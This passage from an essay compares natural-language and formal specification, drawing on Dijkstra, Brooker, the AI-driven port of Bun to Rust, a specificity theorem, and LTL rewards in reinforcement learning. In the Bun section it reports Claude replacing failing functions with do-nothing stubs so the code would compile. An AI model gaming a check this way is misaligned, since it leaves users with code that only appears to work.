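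The same rules cannot catch a formula that is consistent but wrong, because they do not check it against the speaker's intent. The strong until in the parcel formula is well formed in LTL, but it still rejects the detour round the building.

Dijkstra's own account of programming languages shows the limits of what formal rules can catch. He explains that machine code had almost no redundancy, so a slip usually produced another valid program and a wrong answer. High-level languages turned many silly mistakes into error messages. If a programmer declares that a variable holds a number and later stores a name in it, the compiler can report the conflict. But Dijkstra adds that a machine running a high-level language is still "perfectly capable of carrying out nonsensical instructions". Formal rules can detect conflicts between parts of a text, so they can catch a departure from the author's intent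 only if the text contains enough of that intent for the mistake to contradict it.

### English with a fixed grammar

Dijkstra then imagines a history in which people could only ever communicate with computers in their native languages. He guesses that computer science would have consisted mainly of the "black art" of getting from those languages to a well-defined formal system, and that this might have taken a few thousand years.

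People who need exact results from English tend to build something of the kind. Lawyers open a contract by defining its terms, and armies use the standard vocabulary and fixed formats that Freestone describes. Designers of controlled languages go further and restrict English to a formal grammar, so that every sentence it allows has one meaning.

Researchers at the University of Zurich began developing Attempto Controlled English in the 1990s. A program translates each text written in it into logic, using a fixed rule to pick one reading where ordinary grammar allows two. A phrase like "from the dock" goes with the verb, not the noun before it, so "The robot takes the parcel from the dock" means that the robot collects the parcel there. An author who means the parcel that came in at the dock, wherever it is now, has to say so in a relative clause. The rule settles one of the ambiguities in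 the parcel instruction, but people who don't know the rule can still take the sentence the other way and see nothing wrong with it.

Inform 7, which Graham Nelson released in 2006 for writing text adventure games, works on a similar principle. The line of code "The lamp is in the Kitchen" puts a lamp in the kitchen. Someone who has never programmed can read much of an Inform game's source code straight away, but to write a game they have to know which sentences the compiler accepts.

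Hackaday's *Programming in Plain English* (2020) describes the same difficulty in another English-like language. The commands "erase the screen" and "blank out the screen" both work, but "blank the screen" doesn't. The language's makers explain in *Plain English Programming* that their parser looks for the types and routines it needs and ignores other words as far as it can, so a programmer can use "given", "using" or "with" in the same place. This makes it more forgiving than most compilers, but a word the programmer chose carefully may have no effect. The definition of adding one number to another begins with an English sentence and ends in machine code.

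Controlled languages show that a text can read as English and still have an exact meaning. They are harder to write than to read, because the writer must follow grammar rules that can't be guessed from ordinary English. This partly supports Dijkstra's guess, but his figure of thousands of years assumes that English is the only way to communicate with a computer, which has never been true. Programming languages already exist, and a person instructing a language model in English can switch to one mid-sentence.

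### Machines that accept ordinary English

At the end of the note, Dijkstra says he suspects that machines programmed in natural language would be as hard to make as to use. He calls this a "gut feeling" and offers no argument for it.

Others were already building systems for programming in natural language. *Toward Natural Language Computation* (Biermann and Ballard, 1980) presented the Natural Language Computer (NLC), which let a person at a display terminal do a limited amount of programming in English. Biermann and Ballard argued that careful design could overcome some of the critics' objections and that others might be "simply wrong". *An Experimental Study of Natural Language Programming* (Biermann, Ballard and Sigmon, 1983) describes a test in which 23 people typed English commands to solve matrix problems like those in a first programming course. NLC processed 81% of their sentences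 correctly.

An 81% success rate per sentence was impressive for the time but far too low for a program that runs unattended. If errors were independent, a ten-sentence solution would be processed without error only 12% of the time, since 0.81¹⁰ ≈ 0.12. The rate is much more tolerable for someone who can see when a command has gone wrong and rephrase it. Miller's students couldn't do this, because they wrote whole procedures for a clerk who never replied.

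Progress beyond such narrow subjects was slow. Stephen Wolfram, the creator of Mathematica, wrote in a 2010 blog post that a few years earlier he would have called programming in natural language hopeless. He changed his mind after his question-answering system, Wolfram|Alpha, handled free-form questions much better than he had expected. Coding agents now write large programs from instructions in English.

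Dijkstra was right that machines programmable in natural language would be hard to make, as it took more than forty years. But that difficulty falls once on a model's developers, not on its users, and a newcomer can get a working program from the model in an afternoon. Knowing whether it is the right program takes more skill, and here Dijkstra's remark about nonsense that isn't obvious still applies.

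### Brooker's reply: precision through conversation

Marc Brooker, an engineer at Amazon Web Services who works on AI agents, answered Dijkstra in December 2025 in *On the success of 'natural language programming'*. He grants that English is ambiguous and that symbolic reasoning is powerful, but argues that people have always specified almost all programs in natural language. Customers and managers tell programmers what they want, usually in vague terms. This tends to work because programmers know what similar users have needed and ask questions. When a customer requests a daily average, for example, the programmer asks whether that means the mean or the median.

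Brooker thinks that people arrive at a specification through corrections, and that language models let them do this with a computer. Once a person and the model have settled what "average" means, the person can use the word in later requests without explaining it again. In Brooker's view, critics wrongly imagine a single messy message that a machine must turn into a perfect program, and they count every correction as a failure.

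Brooker is right about where requirements come from, but a programmer used to turn the customer's English into a formal text, and often found gaps in the requirements while writing it. A customer can talk about averages without choosing between mean and median, but a programmer has to pick one to write the code. Brooker's argument therefore holds only if a language model will notice such choices and raise them. The experiments on clarifying questions give limited support for that, since agents often picked an interpretation without telling anyone.

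The example also supports Dijkstra's case in one respect. The conversation about averages ends with the word "median", which has a mathematical definition. The conversation establishes which of two meanings the customer wants, but both were already exact because someone had formalised them. Where no such definition exists, as with "professional styling", a conversation can keep narrowing down the request without ever making it exact.

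Brooker concedes that some work needs more than conversation. One of his cases is Paxos, a procedure by which several computers agree on a value even if some of them fail. He traces a common bug in programs that use Paxos to an ambiguity in *Paxos Made Simple*, a prose explanation by the procedure's inventor, Leslie Lamport. Lamport holds that prose is the wrong way to describe algorithms precisely. Exactness can also be necessary because of law, security or other programs that rely on the result. Brooker adds that a wrong answer may not be obviously wrong, in which case nobody knows that the conversation should continue.

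In such cases he expects programmers to go back to symbols, whether in Rust, in the database language SQL or in TLA+, a formal language for describing systems like Paxos. He doesn't count that as a failure, because they can use English instead of symbols everywhere else. He also describes a system, built by colleagues, that turns a written policy into logical rules, looks for contradictions and has the customer review the rules, so the conversation is about a formal text.

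Dijkstra and Brooker disagree less than the titles of their essays suggest. Both want symbols where a result must be exact. Brooker believes that the results of most programs don't matter much, but he gives no figures to support this. If he is right, most programs can be specified in English. Dijkstra's position is stronger if programs that seem unimportant often turn out to have others depending on them.

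### Porting Bun from Zig to Rust

A large project from 2026 seems at first to refute Dijkstra. Bun is a program that runs JavaScript outside a web browser. Its creator, Jarred Sumner, wrote it in Zig, which requires programmers to release memory explicitly, and memory mistakes kept causing leaks and crashes. The language Rust turns many of those mistakes into compiler errors. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes how up to 64 copies of Anthropic's model Claude translated Bun into Rust in 11 days in May, while Sumner supervised them in English.

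Sumner estimates that three engineers who knew the code would have needed about a year. The model's work would have cost around $165,000 at public prices. Sumner isn't a neutral witness, because he works for Anthropic, which bought Bun in December 2025. But outsiders can check part of his account. Willison (2026) searched his own copy of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, and found a version of Bun newer than the latest regular release, as Sumner had said.

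If the estimate is even roughly right, English saved the user an enormous amount of work, but the Zig program, rather than the English, specified what Bun should do, in 535,496 lines across 1,448 files. When an agent needed to know how Bun treats some odd input, the answer was in the file it was translating. *Bun (the js runtime) is being vibe-ported from zig to rust* (2026) reproduces the opening lines of the agents' guide, which call for a draft that "captures the logic faithfully" even if it doesn't compile yet. For each file, one copy of Claude wrote the draft, two others reviewed it, and a fourth applied corrections.

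Bun's tests were a second formal specification. The team had written them in TypeScript, a relative of JavaScript, so the tests could check the Rust version unchanged. On one of the three platforms that Sumner reports, the suite has 60,624 tests and nearly 1.4 million individual checks. He merged the new code once all the tests passed, with none skipped or deleted.

The agents got their translation instructions from a guide written in English. Sumner discussed Zig and Rust patterns with Claude for about three hours, and Claude wrote up the discussion as the guide. Gergely Orosz, in *What can we learn from Bun's rapid Rust rewrite with AI?* (2026), reports that it is 600 lines long and quotes some of the rules. One bans a list of named Rust libraries, and another bans Rust's "async" functions, because Bun has its own way of handling tasks that wait. These rules are English sentences, but most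 of their important nouns are names from Zig or Rust. The guide is a small example of what Dijkstra predicted, because its author started with English and moved towards something more exact.

English on its own was less reliable. After the first drafts, Sumner wanted the agents to fix the compiler errors in each crate, Rust's unit of compiled code. Claude took "let's get all the crates to compile" as permission to replace the faulty functions with stubs, which compile but do no work. The instruction didn't say that the functions should still do their job, which any colleague would have assumed. A formal criterion such as "the compiler reports no errors" would not have helped, because the stubs satisfy it. Sumner told the reviewing agents to reject any workaround that needed a paragraph of justification, and the problem stopped within hours. This is an example of Brooker's loop, and it depended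 on an expert reading the output.

In another case he replaced English instructions with limits on memory and processor use, enforced by the operating system. Some tests use up the machine's memory, disk or network connections, and he found that asking in English to keep them apart wasn't enough.

The formal specifications had gaps as well. By July, users and developers had found 19 faults that the agent's port introduced, all of which the team has fixed. A formal text has one meaning only within its own language, and most of the faults came from code that looks the same in Zig and Rust but means different things. In Zig, "assert" is a function that checks a condition, and the condition runs in every build of the program. The Rust version used "debug_assert!", which is removed from release builds along with the condition inside it. One such condition also added a file to the list that Bun's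 development server uses for reloading pages, so release builds never added the file, and reloading broke for some projects.

Another fault involved the size of a storage block. The original Zig code set it at 2,048, but the agent left a temporary value of 64 in the port, and no test caught the difference. This cut the number of long file names that Bun could hold from 8.4 million to 270,272, and real projects exceeded that limit.

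The Zig code also differed slightly from what Sumner wanted, which was the same behaviour without the memory errors. A completely faithful translation would have kept those errors, and the actual translation carried over at least one old counting error. Rust's compiler accounted for part of the difference between the old program and the intended one, though about 4% of the new code is in blocks marked "unsafe", where Rust relaxes some of its checks.

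Andrew Kelley, who created Zig and had fallen out with Sumner, objects to the reliance on tests. In *My Thoughts on the Bun Rust Rewrite*, Kelley (2026) asks how a test suite that missed so many bugs in the Zig version could be enough to validate a million lines of unreviewed code. He is right that passing the tests doesn't show that the new program is free of such bugs. But the tests had a narrower purpose in the port, which was to reveal where the new program behaved differently from the old one, and tests that miss a rare crash can still do that well. Sumner also relied on the reviewing agents, the compiler and his own reading of much of the code. He reports that the new version fixes 128 bugs still present in the last Zig release. That compares well with 19 new faults, though these are only the ones people had found within two months.

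Orosz names three conditions for repeating the feat: a motivated engineer who knows the code very well, a test suite robust enough that any program that passes it works, and a willingness to spend a lot on the model without knowing how well it will do. He considers the last condition the least important, because models are already good at this kind of translation. A new program has no earlier version to consult and usually no such tests. Li and colleagues' freelance projects, in which the requirements came from a client, are much closer to the situation Dijkstra had in mind. On those projects, GPT-5.6 Luna failed about half the time even after asking questions.

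## When a formal text is shorter than a description

Wagner and colleagues, in a 2026 paper at the machine-learning conference ICML, try to calculate how exact a task has to be before symbols save effort, which neither Dijkstra nor Brooker works out. They compare the lengths of an English description and a formal text. Their "specificity crossover theorem" holds that if a task fixes enough detail and the formal language is compact enough, the formal text can't be longer than the English description.

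### Specificity, entropy, redundancy and the translation gap

The theorem measures everything in bits, like the earlier example of a parcel that could belong in any of eight equally likely labs.

Suppose the user has one acceptable output in mind, Y. The entropy H(Y) is the average number of bits it takes to identify Y among all possible outputs. For that parcel, H(Y) is 3.

Task specificity, σ, is how much of that information the result must contain to be acceptable. If any of the four labs on the ground floor will do, σ = log₂ 8 − log₂ 4 = 1 bit. If any lab will do, σ is 0, and if only one will do, σ is 3 bits, the same as H(Y). The general definition uses mutual information, I(Y;Ŷ), the number of bits of information about Y that the generated output Ŷ contains. Wagner and colleagues define σ as the smallest value of I(Y;Ŷ) at which Ŷ is acceptable with probability above 1 − ε, where ε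 is a small tolerance for failure. "Generate a poem" has low σ because the poem the user imagined has little bearing on which other poems would be acceptable.

A formal text is usually longer than the minimum of H(Y) bits, because it contains brackets, keywords and repeated names. This difference is the redundancy R.

The translation gap Δ is the extra length that comes from using a general-purpose language for a particular domain. An efficient language gives short expressions to whatever its speakers say often, and those may not be the things that are common in the domain. Wagner and colleagues give the example of bananas, which are mostly yellow in pictures, although people rarely say "yellow banana". To put invented numbers on it, suppose 90% of pictured bananas are yellow and 10% green, but people who mention the colour say "yellow" and "green" equally often. A code fitted to the pictures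 needs 0.47 bits per banana on average, while a code fitted to speech needs 1 bit. The gap is 0.53 bits. In general,

Δ = Σ p(y) log₂ ( p(y) / q(y) )

where p(y) is the probability of output y in the domain and q(y) is the probability that ordinary language use assigns to it. Δ is never negative, and it is zero only if the two match everywhere.

### Deriving the threshold

In Wagner and colleagues' model, the user turns Y into a task, describes the task in English, and a system generates Ŷ from the description. Since Ŷ depends on Y only through the description, it can't contain more information about Y than the description does. An acceptable result requires σ bits, so the description must carry at least σ bits, and English adds the gap:

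L(English) ≥ σ + Δ

The formal text spells out the whole output, however little of it the task requires:

L(formal) = H(Y) + R

English can be shorter only if σ + Δ < H(Y) + R, which puts the threshold at

σ* = H(Y) + R − Δ

With H(Y) = 1,000 bits, R = 100 and Δ = 300, the threshold is 800.

| Specificity σ | English, at least | Formal text | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 800 | 1,100 | English may be shorter |
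| 900 | 1,200 | 1,100 | the formal text is shorter |

Below the threshold, the theorem does not guarantee that an English description is shorter. At σ = 500, a wordy description could easily exceed 1,100 bits, because 800 is only the minimum.

Wagner and colleagues also point out that different parts of a task can use different languages. Suppose the 500-bit task has two independent halves, each with R = 50 and Δ = 150. The first half has an entropy of 600 bits but needs only 100 of them, so English takes 250 bits and a formal text 650. The second half has an entropy of 400 bits and needs all of them, so English takes 550 bits and a formal text 450. Using English for the first half and a formal text for the second takes 700 bits, compared with 800 for English throughout and 1,100 for formal text throughout. Sumner's port of Bun divided the work in roughly this way, with English for the general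 approach and tests for exact behaviour.

### Describing one picture exactly

Wagner and colleagues use a small colour image of 250 × 250 pixels to show how long a fully specific description has to be. Each pixel has three colour values of 8 bits, so the image takes 250 × 250 × 24 = 1,500,000 bits. A character from an alphabet of 32 carries at most 5 bits, so a text that singles out one image from all possible images needs about 300,000 characters, the length of a novel.

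This calculation gives 300,000 characters for any text in that alphabet, whether English or code, so it doesn't yet favour formal languages. In practice English needs more characters, because much of it is predictable. Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, estimated in 1951 that printed English carries roughly one bit per letter, which would make the description about five times as long.

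Nearly all possible images are also random noise that nobody would request. Wagner and colleagues acknowledge that the images people want form a much smaller set, so H(Y) is much smaller too. They still use noise for a cleaner version of the argument. If every pixel is random, no file format can compress the image, so R is zero and any gap puts the threshold below H(Y). This proves that a crossover exists for noise, but gives little indication of where it lies for portraits.

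### When the crossover disappears

σ can't exceed H(Y), so the threshold matters only if it lies below H(Y), which requires Δ to be larger than R. With R = 400 in the example, σ* would be 1,100 and English could be the shorter choice even for a task that fixes everything. Wagner and colleagues state this condition. They expect it to hold because designers fit formal languages to their domains, but they measure neither quantity.

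*VeriContest* (Xie, Pawagi and colleagues, 2026), a set of 1,006 programming-contest problems, gives some rough evidence on length. The median problem takes 206 words to describe in English, 33 lines to solve in Rust, and 26 lines to specify formally. Assuming eight words or symbols a line, the specification is about as long as the description. Contest descriptions often include worked examples, so the English could probably be shorter. Formal text is therefore not obviously shorter than a description, even for problems with exact answers.

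A short text can also take a long time to write. Wagner and colleagues concede that the effort of learning a formal language may raise the threshold, but they say it "should not eliminate the crossover". Their formula doesn't support this for a beginner. Suppose learning the notation takes as much effort as writing 1,000 bits. For someone with a single task, the threshold rises from 800 to 1,800, above the maximum of 1,000. Over ten tasks, learning adds 100 bits per task, so the threshold is 900. In this example, the threshold falls below the maximum only for someone with more than five tasks.

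The theorem assumes that one message is enough, but Wagner and colleagues note that repeated attempts make the English longer in total. Ghosh (2026), in *Less Back-and-Forth*, compared raw prompts, prompts improved with a checklist, and prompts that had the model ask clarifying questions. The tasks were summarising, planning, explaining and coding, on ChatGPT, Claude and Grok. Out of 8 points, the answers averaged 5.67 with raw prompts, 6.67 with clarifying questions and 7.50 with the checklist. The checklist prompts also used the fewest tokens (word fragments) on average. All three kinds of prompt were in English, so the study doesn't compare English with formal notation, but it shows that the length of the first message is a poor measure of the total tokens used.

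### Formal texts that leave things open

In the theorem, the formal text is the output itself, such as the finished program or the pixels of the picture. The parcel formula differs because it leaves the route and the timing open. Similarly, a contract for a sorting program can require the result to be in ascending order and contain the same items as the input, without specifying which of the dozens of known methods to use. Wagner and colleagues' definition of a formal language allows for such texts, but their cost for formal texts doesn't.

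If a logic can leave out whatever the task leaves open, the length of its specification also falls with σ. That length is at least σ plus the logic's own gap, Δ′, which is small for tasks that its vocabulary covers well and large for those it covers awkwardly. The comparison with English then depends on Δ and Δ′. If both gaps stay constant as σ changes, specificity doesn't affect the comparison, and there is no crossover. The theorem is therefore a good guide for deciding whether to describe a program or write it, but not for choosing between English and temporal logic.

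### The lower bound at low specificity

The bound on English is also too high when any output is acceptable. In that case, σ is 0 and the user can send an empty message, which is 0 bits long, but the formula gives a minimum of 0 + Δ, or 300 bits in the example. Wagner and colleagues don't discuss this case in the paper or its two appendices.

The error comes from adding the whole gap, Δ, to the length of every description. Δ is the extra length needed to describe an output completely, and a description that conveys only part of the information may not need all of it. One fix is to add Δ in proportion to the information conveyed. An English description then needs at least σ(1 + Δ/H(Y)) bits, or 1.3σ in the example, which is 0 bits at σ = 0, 650 at σ = 500 and 1,170 at σ = 900. The threshold moves from 800 to about 846, so there is still a crossover.

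But the gap may not be spread evenly. English can easily convey that a picture shows two dogs on grass, but it is bad at conveying the exact green of each blade. If the whole gap comes from details that the task doesn't fix, a description at σ = 900 could be as short as 900 bits, which is shorter than the formal text. The full 300-bit gap is certain to apply only at full specificity, where the description must convey everything. The guarantee that the formal text is shorter therefore holds at full specificity and becomes increasingly doubtful below it.

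### Whether shared context can shrink the gap

Wagner and colleagues argue that the gap will persist however good models become, because English has to serve every subject. They prove that if one language serves several domains, its average gap consists of the mismatch between the language and the average of the domains, and a measure of how much the domains differ from one another.

The second part comes from English being open-ended, and it can never exceed log₂ n bits, the number needed to specify one of n domains. For a million domains that is 20 bits, or four characters in the 32-character alphabet. A large average gap must therefore come mostly from the first part, which is due to English being a poor fit even for the average domain. Two people who share a context can reduce that part by agreeing on new words or new uses for old ones.

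Psychologists have studied this with reference games, in which one player repeatedly describes pictures so that a partner can pick them out. Players shorten their descriptions greatly over the rounds, and the labels they settle on are specific to the pair. In Herbert Clark and Deanna Wilkes-Gibbs's 1986 version, one player began with a long sentence about a person ice skating with two arms out in front, and within six rounds said only "the ice skater". If context cuts the gap in the numerical example from 300 bits to 80, less than the redundancy of 100, the crossover disappears. But users of a formal language can also define abbreviations, which reduces R and helps restore the crossover.

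In *Human Learning by Model Feedback*, Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2023) looked for similar changes when the partner is an image generator. They collected prompts that Midjourney users posted in a public channel in early 2023. After cleaning the data, they had 169,620 prompts from 30,394 users. A program grouped the prompts into 107,051 threads, each an attempt at one picture. The researchers treated a request to enlarge an image as a sign that the user was satisfied.

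Prompts that led to such a request averaged 16.67 words, compared with 14.78 for the rest. In the 645 threads with at least ten prompts, the average prompt grew longer and its sentences more complex. The share of "magic words" also rose, meaning terms such as "8K" and "highly detailed" that add little to the content but that users believe improve the picture. Wagner and colleagues, one of whom also co-wrote the Midjourney study, cite the growing length as direct support for their framework. They interpret the magic words as a way for users to reduce the translation gap.

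The study gives the theorem less support than that suggests. Its users had no formal language to switch to, so it couldn't show anyone reaching the point where a formal text would be shorter. Average prompt length also levelled off within ten prompts, at a tiny fraction of 300,000 characters. Don-Yehiya and colleagues found that prompts that started long tended to get shorter. They sorted threads by whether the last prompt was longer than the first, and found that both groups approached a similar length, which they suggest may be a good range for the model. Some of that convergence could be a statistical artefact, because this sorting tends to put threads with unusually short first prompts in the group that got longer.

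Midjourney did not learn from the thread, so the user had to do all the adapting, and the prompts got longer, whereas a human pair's descriptions in a reference game would have got shorter. Prompts might shrink with a system that remembers earlier requests, but this study can't test that, and the differences it found were small. A classifier given only the prompt correctly predicted whether the user was satisfied 58.2% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

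### How well models use formal specifications

The theorem counts bits and assumes the reader can use all of them. Xie and colleagues tested this assumption for language models. For each contest problem, a model had to write a Rust program from the English description, from an expert-checked formal specification, or from both. The specifications are contracts for Verus, a tool that checks proofs about Rust programs. One problem is to find the first and last positions of a number in a sorted list. Its contract requires the input to be sorted and states, among other things, that the answer is a pair of −1s if the number never occurs. A program counted as correct if it passed every test, taking no more than a second on each.

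The table gives the percentage of problems solved at the first attempt by five of the ten models.

| Model | English | Formal specification | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 97.5 | 77.4 | 84.5 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 94.1 | 80.6 | 89.9 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 95.4 | 77.2 | 80.6 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 93.8 | 82.0 | 83.8 |
| Qwen 3.6 | 82.5 | 43.9 | 51.6 |

All ten models did best with English alone and worst with the specification alone. Most surprisingly, adding an exact statement of the task to the English made every model worse.

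Xie and colleagues suspect the cause is the training data, which contain many programming problems in English but few formal specifications paired with code. They report that models often copied the types `int` and `nat` from the specification into the program. Verus allows these types only in specifications and proofs, so the program failed even when its method was right. A better prompt or a little training might remove this notational mistake. The problems also come from the public sites LeetCode and Codeforces, so a model may recognise an English description and recall a solution, which would inflate the advantage of English. The experiment shows that these models read Verus contracts less well than familiar English, which is not enough to conclude that they can't use formal input in general.

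*Programming by Backprop* (2025) found the opposite with Python, a language that models know very well. After being fine-tuned on instructions, models carried them out better when the instructions were Python code than when they were equivalent descriptions in plain language. The paper suggests that plain language may be ambiguous and wordy, or that models may reason better from code because of their earlier training. The second explanation would also fit the Verus results, since in both cases the models did better with the more familiar kind of text. However, the models here had to absorb the instructions during training, while Xie and colleagues put them in the prompt.

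Making an English prompt more like a program can also make a model follow it less closely. In *FASTRIC*, Jin (2025) wrote instructions for a kindergarten maths tutor at four levels of explicitness, from a short description to numbered steps that say when to ask, when to wait and which words to use. Jin scored each model on how closely it followed the intended procedure, with 1 as a perfect score. DeepSeek-V3.2 scored 1.00 at the three most explicit levels. ChatGPT-5 reached 0.90 at the third level but fell to 0.39 at the fourth, and the much smaller Phi-4 had no stable best level. The study used only one tutoring task, so the exact scores mean little, but the results are enough to show that more explicit wording doesn't always help.

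Some evidence from larger projects favors detailed instructions. In *From Specifications to Implementation in the Gen-AI Era* (Wang, Beigi Rizi and colleagues, 2026), two developers tried several ways of building an app with the coding assistants GitHub Copilot and Cursor, from describing the whole project in a prompt to working through a detailed list of small, checked tasks. The assistants needed small, specific tasks to be useful, and dividing the work well took knowledge of software engineering. The study dates from the summer of 2025, and coding agents have improved a great deal since.

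Ogunseye (2026), in *Specification Format Effects When the Developer Changes from Human to AI*, compared specifications that beginners wrote in different formats. Ten teams of undergraduates, 50 in all, built applications on Base44, a platform that generates software from descriptions. They started with plain text and then rebuilt the application from either visual models or user stories with acceptance criteria. A user story records who wants a feature and why, and the criteria list conditions the software must meet. For the parcel robot, one criterion might be that it never enters the corridor while a cleaner is there.

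User stories did moderately better than visual models, by 0.49 standard deviations, and the remaining errors were more often about layout than logic. The sample is too small to establish that user stories are better. Even if each student counted as a separate observation, with 25 in each group, the 95% confidence interval would include zero, running from about −0.07 to 1.05. Every team had also already built its application once from plain text, so practice could explain any improvement over the first version. User stories are still English in a fixed layout, so their success is not evidence for formal notation. In any format, the quality of the specification correlated strongly with whether the first attempt worked (a rank correlation of 0.70), but students who could explain what makes a specification effective did not write theirs that way.

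## Temporal-logic formulas as tasks for reinforcement learning agents

Language models seem to read formal contracts less well than English because they were trained on fewer of them. An agent trained by reinforcement learning usually reads no text and learns from a reward function instead. A reward function is already as exact as any formula, so exactness can't be the reason to specify the agent's task in temporal logic. However, an exact reward function can still fail to specify the intended task.

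### One penalty for every bad state

Littman and colleagues illustrate this with an agent that has to reach a goal without ever entering a bad state, such as a collision. At the start it can choose between two actions:

- a₁ leads through a bad state for one step and then to the goal.
- a₂ leads to a harmless state and then to the goal with probability 1 − p. With probability p the agent slips into another bad state and stays there for ever.

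Action a₁ always breaks the rule, while a₂ breaks it with probability p, so a₂ is the right choice whenever p is below 1.

Suppose the designer gives 1 point for reaching the goal and takes away r points for each step in a bad state. With discount factor γ, the actions are worth

a₁: −rγ + γ²

a₂: (1 − p)γ² − pr(γ + γ² + γ³ + …) = (1 − p)γ² − prγ/(1 − γ)

Subtracting and dividing by γ shows that the agent prefers a₂ exactly when

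r × (1 − p/(1 − γ)) > pγ

The bracket compares bad steps. Action a₁ costs one, and a₂ costs p/(1 − γ) on average after discounting. If p is below 1 − γ, the bracket is positive, and any penalty above pγ(1 − γ)/(1 − γ − p) produces the right choice. If p is 1 − γ or more, no penalty does. With γ = 0.8:

| Slip probability p | Average bad steps from a₂ | Penalty needed |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.5 | above 0.16 |
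| 0.19 | 0.95 | above 3.04 |
| 0.3 | 1.5 | none works |

At p = 0.3, raising the penalty only makes a₂ look worse. A bonus of more than 0.48 for each bad step would produce the right choice, but Littman and colleagues dismiss that because it rewards the agent for bumping into things. For far-sighted agents, a suitable penalty exists for an even smaller range of p. With γ = 0.99, p must be below 0.01.

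In LTL the task is ¬b U g, where b means the agent is in a bad state and g means it is at the goal. Action a₁ never satisfies this formula, and a₂ satisfies it with probability 1 − p, so an agent that maximises its chance of satisfying the formula picks a₂ for every p below 1.

The example depends on giving every bad state the same penalty. A designer who knew the map could penalise only the state that a₁ passes through, and a penalty of 0.8 would then be enough for any p below 1. But that designer has already worked out which action is right and encoded it in the reward. The same reward would be wrong in another building, where ¬b U g would still specify the task correctly.

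### Tasks that no Markov reward expresses

Abel and colleagues proved that standard reward functions, which they call Markov rewards, cannot express some tasks, even if the designer gives every state and action its own number. In one of their definitions, a task is a set of acceptable policies, and a reward expresses it if those policies are all equally good from the starting state and every other policy is worse.

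In an online summary of the work, DeepMind (2021) gives the example of a robot that must go all the way round a grid, either clockwise or counterclockwise. If a reward makes both loops optimal, a clockwise step and a counterclockwise step must be equally good at every square on the loop. A policy that steps clockwise from square A to square B, and counterclockwise from B back to A, therefore makes only optimal moves. It scores as highly as the loops, yet the robot moves back and forth between two squares forever. No choice of reward values can prevent this, because a Markov reward can't depend on which way the robot was going before.

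A designer who doesn't care about the direction can reward the clockwise loop, which is enough for many purposes. The theorem is a problem only for a designer who wants to leave both directions open to the agent. Abel and colleagues also consider a weaker standard, under which acceptable policies may differ in value as long as each has a higher value than every unacceptable one. Reward functions can express more tasks under that standard.

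"On the Expressivity of Markov Reward" gives an algorithm that finds a suitable reward or reports that none exists, in time that grows polynomially with the size of the problem. The algorithm solves a linear program, which means finding numbers that satisfy a list of linear inequalities. Each inequality requires the acceptable policies to beat a policy that differs from one of them in a single action. In tests on random tasks in environments with a handful of states and actions, some tasks were inexpressible in nearly every setting. The share of expressible tasks fell as the acceptable policies became less alike.

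The algorithm needs the environment's transition probabilities. This is hard to avoid because, by another of their theorems, a task can be expressible in each of several environments even though no single reward expresses it in all of them. Littman and colleagues' complaint about rewards therefore applies beyond their small example. Researchers have since looked for direct tests of whether a Markov reward can express a given ranking of policies. *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* (2024) looks for them in three classes of task, including multi-objective and risk-sensitive tasks.

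All these results concern rewards that don't depend on the agent's history. In Littman and colleagues' example, it is enough to record whether the agent has already entered a bad state. If the agent gets its point at the goal only if it has avoided bad states, a₁ earns nothing and a₂ earns (1 − p)γ² on average, so there is no penalty to tune. In the grid, the fact to record is the direction of the robot's first step. An automaton built from a formula records such facts automatically.

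### The automaton for the parcel task

An automaton has a fixed set of states and moves between them as it reads a trace, one moment at a time. The parcel formula is F(p ∧ F l) ∧ (¬c U g), in which g again means that the cleaners are gone. Its automaton has to record how far the delivery has got and whether the robot is still waiting for the cleaners. There are three stages of delivery and two of waiting, which gives six states, plus one for failure:

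| Parcel | Cleaners not yet gone | Cleaners have gone |
|---|---|---|
| not collected | wait-0 (start) | free-0 |
| collected | wait-1 | free-1 |
| delivered | wait-2 | free-2 (accepting) |

The label p moves the automaton from the first row to the second, and l moves it from the second to the third. The label g moves it from the left column to the right. If p and g hold at the same moment, it makes both moves. In the left column, c without g sends it to the failure state, which it cannot leave. In the right column, c has no effect.

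The next table traces the three earlier runs through the automaton. In "cleaners leave", the robot waits for the cleaners to go. In "detour", they never go, and the robot takes the parcel round the outside. In "shortcut", the robot drives past them at moment 4.

| Moment | Cleaners leave | Detour | Shortcut |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | wait-0 | wait-0 | wait-0 |
| 1 | wait-1 | wait-1 | wait-1 |
| 2 | wait-1 | wait-1 | wait-1 |
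| 3 | free-1 | wait-1 | wait-1 |
| 4 | free-1 | wait-1 | failure |
| 5 | free-2 | wait-2 | failure |
| 6 and after | free-2 | wait-2 | failure |

The detour ends in wait-2, which isn't accepting because strong until requires the cleaners to leave. The version with weak until differs only in that wait-2 is also accepting. But a robot in wait-2 can still fail, for example by driving into the corridor at moment 9, so a single visit to that state doesn't show that the robot has succeeded. Under the usual rule, the Büchi condition, a run is therefore accepted if it visits accepting states infinitely often.

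### Training on the product

Most methods for training an agent on a formula then follow the same steps:

1. A program translates the formula into an automaton.
2. As the agent moves, the labelling function lists the propositions that are true in its current state.
3. The automaton makes the move that corresponds to that list.
4. The agent receives a reward if the automaton is in an accepting state.
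5. A standard learning algorithm improves the policy, treating each pair of environment state and automaton state as one state.

These pairs form the product MDP. If the parcel robot's environment has 200 states, the product has at most 200 × 7 = 1,400 states. The reward is Markov in the product, although it depends on history in the original environment.

Bozkurt, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Control Synthesis from Linear Temporal Logic Specifications using Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, use Q-learning for the last step. Their algorithm keeps an estimate Q(x, a) of how much reward will follow if the agent takes action a in product state x. After each action it adjusts the estimate:

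Q(x, a) ← (1 − α) Q(x, a) + α [ reward + discount × the highest Q in the next state ]

Here α, a number between 0 and 1, sets how far one experience shifts the estimate. The algorithm does not require the transition probabilities. Once the algorithm has finished, the robot takes the action with the highest estimate and runs the automaton alongside to track its current product state.

A reward of 1 for acceptance doesn't by itself make the agent maximise the probability of success, because discounting also favours finishing sooner. Suppose one plan delivers the parcel at step 5 but fails half the time, and another always succeeds at step 20. With γ = 0.9, the faster plan has an expected return of 0.5 × 0.59 = 0.30 and the safe plan 0.12, so the agent chooses the faster one. With γ = 0.99, the returns are 0.48 and 0.82, and the agent correctly chooses the safe plan.

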